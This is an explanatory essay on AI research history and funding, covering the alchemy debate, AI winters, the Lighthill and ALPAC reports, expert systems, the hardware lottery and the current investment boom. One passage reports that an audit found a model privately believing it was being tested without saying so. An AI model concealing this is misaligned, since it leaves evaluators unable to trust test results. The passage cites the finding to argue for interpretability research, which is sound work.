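In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at a leading AI conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant that its methods worked but nobody knew why, whereas Dreyfus had used the word in 1965 for methods that he thought would never reach their goal. Rahimi pointed out that alchemists had also made real advances in metallurgy and glass-making. He thought methods that nobody understood were good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care.

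One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network and makes training much faster. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. The year after the speech, Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made those inputs unstable again in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), and the networks trained just as well. By then, engineers had used the technique successfully for three years with the wrong explanation.

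LeCun called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering usually comes before theory, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He also warned that the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove they would work.

LeCun's history is correct, and it shows that progress can continue without a theory. But the early builders of steam engines had no way to calculate how much improvement was possible. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot published the theory that became the basis of thermodynamics. Thermodynamics shows that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or 21%. Engineers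 could then see how much they could still improve their engines, and that hotter steam would raise the limit. AI has no such formula for how much an ideal learner could learn from a given amount of data.

Nguyen adds that incomplete understanding alone doesn't make a field alchemy, since medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. But a doctor can usually locate a problem at some level, such as a gene, a cell or an organ. When a network behaves strangely, researchers often don't know whether to look for the cause in its neurons, its training data or the training process.

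### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is about theories of minds, rather than the theories of networks that Rahimi and LeCun debated. It argues that building theories of minds into machines has repeatedly been a mistake, and that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers first tried to program in human knowledge of the subject. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and methods based on search or learning overtook the knowledge-based ones as computing power grew cheaper. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers found the losing approach more satisfying to work on.

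The 1987 speech contest fits Sutton's account, and so do LLMs, which developers built without first settling what grammar or common sense is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the winning systems still contain people's ideas. AlexNet, for example, had a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Without it, the network would have had to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of the image. Sutton's examples are therefore better evidence against programming in detailed knowledge than against using any ideas about the structure of a problem.

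Sutton's argument also doesn't favor LLMs in particular, and he expects general intelligence to need a different design. If he is right, someone has to find a better general method. A theory of learning might speed up the search, or trial and error might be enough. Researchers have developed earlier abilities by trial and error, without a theory, but that doesn't show they can reach general intelligence the same way.

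### What theory would still buy

Theory already saves compute in at least one part of training. Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, but trying many values on a huge model takes too much compute. Mathematicians studying infinitely wide networks worked out how the best settings change with size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used this finding in *Tensor Programs V* to tune a model with 40 million parameters and transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model once, and the large model beat the published scores of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

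Understanding intelligence matters more for reliability and safety, because testing is a poor way to establish that something won't happen. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

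Test results can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then give the model a test it should now fail. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models' neurons after unlearning and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, a difference the test alone could not have shown.

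Nguyen concludes that developers might reach AGI mainly by improving measured performance, but that making it safe depends much more on understanding. Mathematical proofs of safety exist for some systems, but they are hard to extend to large networks and generally require an exact definition of safety. Nobody has produced such a definition for a model that can write, program and act on a computer.

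## How did earlier funding booms and busts change AI research?

For roughly its first thirty years, AI research depended on a few government agencies, whose priorities strongly influenced what researchers worked on. AI winters are periods when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the usual account of two, one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

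History only partly supports the idea that funding cycles help explain slow progress on general intelligence. On this account, sponsors buy narrow, useful systems in good times and cut ambitious research first in bad times. But the methods that later proved most general developed largely outside the booms.

### ARPA's open-ended grants

In the 1960s much of the money for AI research came from DARPA, then called the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) says that, by some reports, ARPA spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined. Most of ARPA's AI funding went to Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

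ARPA funded groups it knew, without competitive review, and didn't ask them to deliver anything specific. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT generous grants, returned to its faculty to run a project that ARPA funded, and later served a second term at ARPA.

This funding arrangement was cozy, but it left researchers free to follow their own interests. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master." The same style of funding also produced early computer graphics and the ideas behind the Internet.

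AI researchers were vulnerable because they depended on a handful of rich sponsors. They needed expensive computers and had no products to sell, so they had to persuade those sponsors that spectacular success was near. This pressure may be one reason for bold forecasts such as Herbert Simon's.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was one of the first areas to lose its sponsors. The US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for it for about a decade when an expert committee began to review the results in 1964. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, later attacked speech recognition too.

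ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that no machine could translate general scientific text without human help. A project at Georgetown University had worked on the problem for eight years, but in 1962 people still had to correct its output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. In one study, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

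The early demonstrations had looked much better. In 1954 Georgetown and IBM translated simple, specially selected sentences into clear English. ALPAC printed some of these translations after those that four systems produced about ten years later from a real article on space biology, and the 1954 translations were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". There was also little need for machine translation, since the US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator.

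ALPAC accepted that an agency could fund such research either because the field might be intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's mission, or because it might soon save money or meet a practical need. Sponsors had funded machine translation mostly for practical reasons, and by that standard it had failed, but the committee still thought it wise to continue the research "in the name of science".

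Some scientists feared that sponsors would miss the distinction. According to a letter printed with the report, Pierce had to write a separate statement supporting computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, in case the report ended funding for that too. He recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year and argued that some of the work had to be done on a large scale because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

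Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the subject "almost shameful". The Air Force kept paying for Systran, a Russian-to-English system, but Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* describes this as development rather than research. The cuts therefore left an existing product funded and mainly reduced research into better methods, which ALPAC had wanted to continue.

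### Lighthill's argument

In 1971 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. He was an outsider to the field and studied it for about two months. In his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he made an early version of the claim that AI succeeds at narrow tasks but gets no closer to general intelligence.

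Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading printed characters. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both the "bridge" between them and "building robots", covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. Examples included solving common-sense problems and holding a conversation.

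In his view, the main justification for B was what it could contribute to A and C. If it contributed little, AI was not really one field, and automation belonged with engineering and models of the brain with biology and psychology.

He thought A and C had made respectable progress, although less than researchers had hoped. But programs succeeded only when their makers built in detailed knowledge of the subject. DENDRAL, for example, could infer a chemical's structure from laboratory measurements because its makers had carefully studied how the two were related. Chess programs had reached the level of an experienced amateur, but they judged positions with a formula that people had written, and the computer mainly contributed speed. Methods that were supposed to work on any problem had done badly in every area.

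Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets bigger. A program with ten choices at each step must consider ten billion sequences to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. Faster machines would therefore do little for general methods. Human knowledge could narrow the search, but people had to supply it separately for each subject. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever."

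The best evidence against Lighthill was SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd had written at MIT that could discuss blocks on a simulated table in ordinary English. Lighthill admired it but noted that it took a large computer just to hold a slow conversation about a tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method much further. Winograd later came to a similar view. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that Winograd said he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even in its own small world.

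Lighthill predicted that over the next 25 years A and C would grow closer to their neighbouring fields, while B would lose prestige and then funding. He was writing for the body that funded much of this work in Britain, so making the prediction could help it come true.

### Was Lighthill right?

John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* argues that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific task, studying information and problem solving in their own right. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply the council published with the survey, wanted Lighthill's B to stand for "Basic research" because it had its own aim of finding out which mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour.

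This objection has force, because Lighthill's evidence showed that general programs performed badly, which doesn't prove that a field has no subject of its own. McCarthy also conceded that much AI work suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone got a computer to do something new and published a paper announcing it, often without explaining how the program worked. He complained that a newsletter printed computer chess tournament results as if nobody could look inside the programs to find out why they had lost.

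Lighthill's scepticism about general programs was reasonable in 1972. He thought a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge was unrealistic before 2000, and nobody had built one by then. But he was wrong to think that learning from examples could work for speech only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes how IBM trained a statistical system on a huge collection of text, including 100 million words of legal documents. By 1984 it could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence.

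The survey was also less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020) finds in *What is science for?* that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, a standard that most category B work was bound to fail. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, Britain's leading AI centre.

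Michie had drawn a similar map of the field in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge, and Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his version on it. In 1982 Lighthill wrote approvingly that the atmosphere his report created had let the university reorganise its AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This history is a reason not to treat the report as a neutral verdict with incidental financial consequences, though it doesn't refute the argument about combinatorial explosion.

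According to an introduction to the archived report, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but Britain didn't attempt another major programme until after a review meeting in 1982.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In the United States, Haigh writes, Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research that wasn't directly related to military needs, because it was worried about the military's power over universities. The agency became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", and its grants came with more conditions. AI researchers who still took its money had to show more clearly how their work would help the military.

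Haigh disputes the usual history, in which these changes and Lighthill's report started a first AI winter. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 23% a year over that period, compared with about 19% a year before 1973. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

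Computing as a whole was growing too. US universities awarded more than six times as many computer science degrees in 1980–81 as ten years earlier. But this growth is unlikely to explain all of SIGART's, because SIGART grew much faster than the ACM, whose total membership rose by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

Membership measures interest rather than funding, since a researcher can join a society in the same year a laboratory loses its grant. Haigh calls his figures a first step, and they provide little evidence about Britain. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field collapsed. He suggests that the cuts fell mostly on a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

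The cuts did change what some researchers worked on. Peter Hart had helped invent an important general search method and worked on a robot at the research institute SRI. When ARPA's money for the robot ran out, he became known for PROSPECTOR, a program containing geologists' knowledge of where to find minerals. Researchers also made such moves because they had begun to conclude that general reasoning methods were useless without a great deal of knowledge. New mathematical work had shown that many of AI's central problems belonged to a class with no known fast general method.

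### Expert systems

PROSPECTOR was an expert system, a program that applies a human expert's knowledge written as rules. In an expert system for assembling computers, a rule might be "if the order includes a disk drive and the cabinet is full, add another cabinet". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply and what follows from them.

Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, wrote down candidate rules and tested them on cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the method, claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a professional's judgement.

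The best-known success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON turned customers' orders into specifications for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Results like this attracted private investors, and by Senator's estimate about $1 billion went into expert systems in 1985. Governments also invested because they feared Japan, which had announced an ambitious computing programme called the Fifth Generation Project. Feigenbaum warned that without massive public investment Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles.

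The weakness of expert systems was that their rules were expensive to keep up to date. When a company's products change, someone has to revise the rules, and a new rule may conflict with an old one. XCON's 480 rules form about 115,000 pairs, and doubling the number of rules would quadruple the pairs to about 460,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. The systems may still have been worth the expense, since even at $200,000 a year each, the staff would have cost about $12 million, well below the savings DEC claimed. But a company that needed a similar team and saved only a tenth as much would have lost money. Many firms that bought software to replace scarce experts found they had to hire specialists who were also scarce to run it.

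Senator also notes that expert systems were unreliable on cases near the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, and often automated only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnostic programs, for example, did little for doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* instead attributes their decline to the specialised computers that many expert systems needed, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop machines. But cheaper hardware wouldn't have reduced the cost of maintaining the rules, so hardware can't be the whole explanation.

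Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas and moved from laboratories into start-ups at about the same time. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses, so heavy promotion alone doesn't explain why expert systems failed. The basic method behind expert systems survived as part of other software, including databases, often under names such as "business logic".

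### Strategic Computing and Cyc

DARPA returned to AI on a large scale in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. It promised Congress military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers were faster. It therefore put much of the programme's effort into improving hardware and combining those methods, which still had basic flaws.

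Speech recognition, which DARPA soon organised around contests, went well. Other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle. It later shifted its computing research towards large numerical calculations. Still, a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that DARPA had funded laid an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

The boom also paid for a direct attempt at general intelligence. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, set out to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. An industrial consortium, which the US government supported in response to Japan, funded the project. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to know enough to learn the rest by reading.

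Cyc had 24.5 million rules by 2017, about 50,000 times as many as the first version of XCON, but IEEE Spectrum judged it nowhere near general intelligence. According to Haigh, part of the problem was that nobody could make such a large body of knowledge consistent. The project continued for decades, moving to a private company when the consortium began to fall apart in 1994. Its general goal and long duration were not enough to make the approach succeed, although critics of short-term funding might have expected better results.

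### How the winter got its name

In 1984, while the boom was still growing, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual meeting called "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale warned that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster." He described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, Japan gave up, every start-up collapsed, and researchers had to rename their projects to get money. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

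Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, and by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at the height of the boom. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Haigh therefore dates the real AI winter from the late 1980s and thinks it lasted about two decades, longer than in Senator's account. He says less about other countries, but notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

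### Did the winter slow research or free it?

The winter made it harder to start a career in AI because scarcer grants supported fewer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that large numbers of established professors left the field.

He also finds that research became more varied once people lost confidence in the dominant approach. Judea Pearl developed networks that updated probabilities as evidence arrived, whereas older systems treated statements as either true or false. Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, as insects do, instead of planning every move in advance. Other researchers bred computer programs by recombining the most successful ones. Some of these ideas faded, but Pearl's had a lasting influence, and Brooks's company sold millions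 of robotic vacuum cleaners.

However, much of this variety began before the bust. Pearl was working on his networks by the mid-1980s, and IBM's statistical speech research dated from the 1970s. In 1986, at the height of the boom, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential paper on backpropagation, a way to train neural networks with several layers. The winter may still have helped these ideas gain attention by weakening their main rival.

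Neural networks had done badly in the earlier boom. By the 1980s they had nearly vanished from AI textbooks, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Researchers continued the work in psychology and engineering departments, and later under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Funding came from sponsors with practical interests. Bell Labs developed networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort mail automatically. IBM had supported statistical speech recognition because it hoped to sell more mainframes.

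A fall in support for "AI" therefore hurt these projects less than it hurt expert systems. They still struggled, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. No one can say how much sooner they would have succeeded with more money, because the chips and data they needed arrived during the same years. Historians also pay most attention to the ideas that eventually won, and nobody has counted the promising ones that were dropped for lack of a grant.

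The AI winter probably discouraged people from working openly on general intelligence. Senator writes that funders tended to favor specific applications, such as understanding images or language, over more general approaches. Brooks complained in 1991, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". By the early 2010s, researchers who had once gathered at two general conferences were spread over about a dozen specialized ones, a split resembling the one Lighthill had predicted.

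But some of the specialised work later contributed to general methods. In 1996 a company began to sell cheque-reading machines that used Bell Labs' digit recognition, which Yann LeCun had helped to develop. Lighthill would have called this category A, automation of a particular job. In 2012, AlexNet used nearly the same network design as the digit recogniser, on a much larger scale.

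## What does the present boom pay for?

AlexNet's makers trained it on graphics cards that Nvidia sold mostly to video game players. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

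Anthropic is one of the companies using those chips. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. The notes become more valuable as the company's value rises, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

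Most of this money goes to large neural networks and the machines that run them. It has made other methods harder to test on a large scale, but it has also paid for the most general AI systems so far.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks. In a network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each input has a separate parameter for each output, so the layer needs a million multiplications. None of these depends on the result of another, so a chip could in principle do thousands at once. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well, but they do most things in sequence and lose time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics cards do simple arithmetic in parallel because they have to draw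 millions of pixels.

Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning by the late 1980s, and Hooker blames unsuitable hardware for much of the delay in getting them to work. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

In the expert-systems era, the available tools favored logic-based AI over neural networks. AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that were good for logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Most special-purpose AI computers also suited logic.

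Today the disadvantage falls on methods that don't fit AI chips. Capsule networks, for instance, were an attempt to make image recognition cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips tuned to multiply large grids of numbers. If a new method needs a tenth as many calculations as a standard network, but the chip performs them at a fiftieth of its usual speed, the method takes five times as long, and researchers may conclude that it doesn't work. By the figures Hooker cites, a chip designed for it would cost $30 million to $80 million and take two or three years to develop. Few manufacturers would take that risk for an unproven method.

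*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the hardware lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that existing machines can run, as happened after AlexNet. Researchers have some influence over hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips still in development, which would give manufacturers a reason to build those chips.

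Nobody knows how many good ideas the hardware lottery has held back, since we can't rerun the history of AI with different chips. Image generators and the systems LeCun favors depend on multiplying grids of numbers, just as LLMs do. The lottery is therefore a bigger obstacle for methods that depart from neural networks, or from their usual building blocks, than for new ways of training those networks. Hooker also worried in 2020, when training GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million, that making networks larger was bringing smaller improvements. Companies have since spent far more, and the models have kept improving.

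### From universities to companies

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, reports that about 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went to work for companies in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. It also reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 uses a broader category, "notable" models, and finds that companies produced more than 90% of them in 2025.

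The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, a university whose computing power stayed the same would fall behind by a factor of about 1,500 in five years. The seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The ranking is incomplete because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

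As a result, academics can still invent new methods but often can't test them at large scale. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that they may also be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about leading models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) raises the concern that researchers who depend on a company's models or free computing time may choose questions that suit its infrastructure. However, companies have released some large models for anyone to download. Much of the recent research on individual neurons used such models, which few universities could have trained themselves.

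Public funding is small by comparison and has become less certain. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%, to about $3.9 billion. The foundation is a major funder of university computer science in the United States. The proposal protected AI as a priority but would have cut many neighbouring fields that AI has drawn on. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the foundation $8.75 billion for the year, half of Anthropic's operating expenses in a single quarter. That budget covers nearly every field of science outside medicine.

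### Have research topics narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined AI papers in a large online archive of preprints. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics and then measured how diverse the topics were each year. One of their measures adds up, over every pair of topics,

pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of the research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half of the research, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one grows to 90%, diversity falls to 0.09. If the shares stay equal but the topics become so similar that the distance is 0.2, diversity falls to 0.05.

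By this measure, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, in the first years of the deep learning boom, and then mostly stagnated from 2017. It declined in only some versions of the analysis, so the finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research. Companies did relatively more work on language, vision, advertising and graphics cards, and less on symbolic methods, health and ethics. But the difference was less clear across the 188 individual organisations they compared. After adjusting for how many papers each had published, the difference between companies and others was clearly larger than chance would produce in only 5 of 18 versions of the calculation. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT and Stanford.

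Later studies find more concentration, especially since ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five publication venues from 2017 to 2025. At one language-focused venue, papers on LLMs rose from almost none to about 445 a year. Papers on machine translation levelled off after about 2019, and there were still few on smaller topics such as grammar correction. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI research into 150 topics and links the decline of some to the dominance of deep learning.

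*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the wording of papers in several sciences. Computer science papers have become more alike, which the paper attributes to the field concentrating on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers have hardly changed. Much of the similarity between papers comes from their format, so the researchers removed 105 stock phrases to reduce this effect.

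Research has declined on some deep learning methods as well as on alternatives to deep learning. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) divides the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021. LLM papers grew 2.4-fold, but seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision. The five topics with the steepest declines included both classical statistical inference and methods for training deep networks.

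These studies count research topics, and we would expect the count to fall if AI became more general, because one method could make several topics unnecessary. Translation, grammar correction and picking out names in a text used to be separate topics partly because each needed its own system, but one LLM now does all three. The count would also fall if the field had committed too early to one approach and abandoned promising ideas, so we can't use it to tell which happened.

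### Why companies pay for general models

Earlier customers mostly bought narrow systems. DEC's expert system for configuring computers may have saved the company millions, but a bank would have had no use for it. A company that spends billions on training an LLM has to sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and students to recover the cost. It therefore has a commercial reason to make the model general, which the makers of expert systems didn't have.

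Customers also want some of the abilities that critics say are missing. A model that could learn a firm's work over months, as a new employee does, would be worth a great deal. Companies have less commercial reason to study why networks generalise, because customers can use a model without knowing how it works. Companies employ some of the largest teams studying how networks work internally, but the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned towards problems with a more direct use.

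Commercial pressure can also distort what "general" means in practice. Developers spend most on the skills that customers will pay for soonest, as Anthropic did with coding.

*AI's False Gods* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the pursuit of scale was a choice and that talk of AGI sustains the funding. It compares the boom to DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion of public money in the 1980s and also relied on more computing power instead of new science. The two are similar, but faster computers didn't make DARPA's methods succeed, whereas scaling has produced models that millions of people pay to use.

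### Bets on other methods

The boom has also paid for companies whose founders think current methods fall short. LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, although it planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. Sutskever has since argued that the field needs new ideas more than it needs larger models. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples.

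The $4 billion that AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence raised is far less than the spending on the main approach. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle run many of the largest data centres, and FactSet (2026) expected their combined capital spending to exceed $690 billion in their 2026 financial years. At that rate, they would spend $4 billion in a little over two days.

That comparison overstates the imbalance in research. Much of the $690 billion pays for machines that serve customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. New ideas also cost little to try at first, and the start-ups can use chips that other companies' spending helped to develop. By past standards, $4 billion is a lot. Researchers with unorthodox ideas had far less during the AI winter, and DARPA's $1 billion for Strategic Computing, roughly $3 billion in today's money, was spread over many projects and about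 ten years.

But investors gave most of the $4 billion to two of the field's most famous researchers. A young researcher with an equally good idea but no reputation could not expect the same funding. The benchmark contests had partly removed that disadvantage.

### Who is paying?

Until recently the five big data-centre companies could pay for expansion with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, shopping and software. Epoch AI found that their capital spending had been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. At those rates, a company that spends $50 billion of its $100 billion operating cash flow this year would spend $145 billion out of $151 billion two years later, and more than its whole cash flow the year after that.

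For the five companies together, spending would overtake the cash they bring in around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle was already spending more than it brought in, while Microsoft would not reach that point until 2028. These dates come from extending past trends and are not full forecasts. Epoch AI notes that AI itself could make the companies' cash flow grow faster.

All five companies are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company buys $10 billion of equipment and expects to use it for five years, it spends the $10 billion at once but deducts only $2 billion a year from its profits. Profits can therefore look healthy while cash runs out. If the chips become obsolete after three years, the company has been overstating its profits.

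The companies have begun to raise money from outside. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the largest data-centre companies would borrow more than $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. Some of the debt doesn't appear in their accounts. According to *The economics of the AI boom*, Meta rents its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana from a joint venture with an investment firm, which owns the building and owes the debt. Counting such arrangements would add about a fifth to the usual figure for spending in 2026.

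### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a boom in which investors pay more than future earnings can justify. People who think AI is in a bubble point to the scale of the spending and its dependence on a few companies. Nvidia's profits don't show whether there is a bubble, because its revenue is other companies' spending on AI and would look just as good if those companies were buying far too many chips. Anthropic's sales are better evidence because they come from people using its models. Their growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company said that lower prices and discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue between those quarters.

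The other side replies that customers want more AI than companies can supply. Jaime Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI-generated text is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic's accounts fit this, since it blamed its operating loss mainly on having to buy computing power at short notice, which costs far more than buying it on long-term contracts. Its price cuts were also small compared with the $5.4 billion growth in its quarterly revenue. However, a shortage only shows that customers want more at today's prices, which may still be too low to pay for the data centres.

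Much of the disagreement is about how long fast growth can last. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equal 13 years of its current revenue, so it could not meet them from revenue if growth stopped now. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter for another year and then stopped, the commitments would equal a little under three years of revenue. Anthropic would still have to pay its staff and other costs, but the commitments would look much less reckless.

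*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) recommends judging each part of the industry separately. It finds that the boom is not a pure bubble, because several of the main companies have real revenue and the equipment shortages are genuine, but it finds more risk where a few private investors set a company's value. It also notes that the Internet transformed the economy even though many people who bought shares at the peak of the dot-com boom lost money. High share prices and a crash would therefore both be poor evidence of whether AI has general ability.

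### What would a crash do now?

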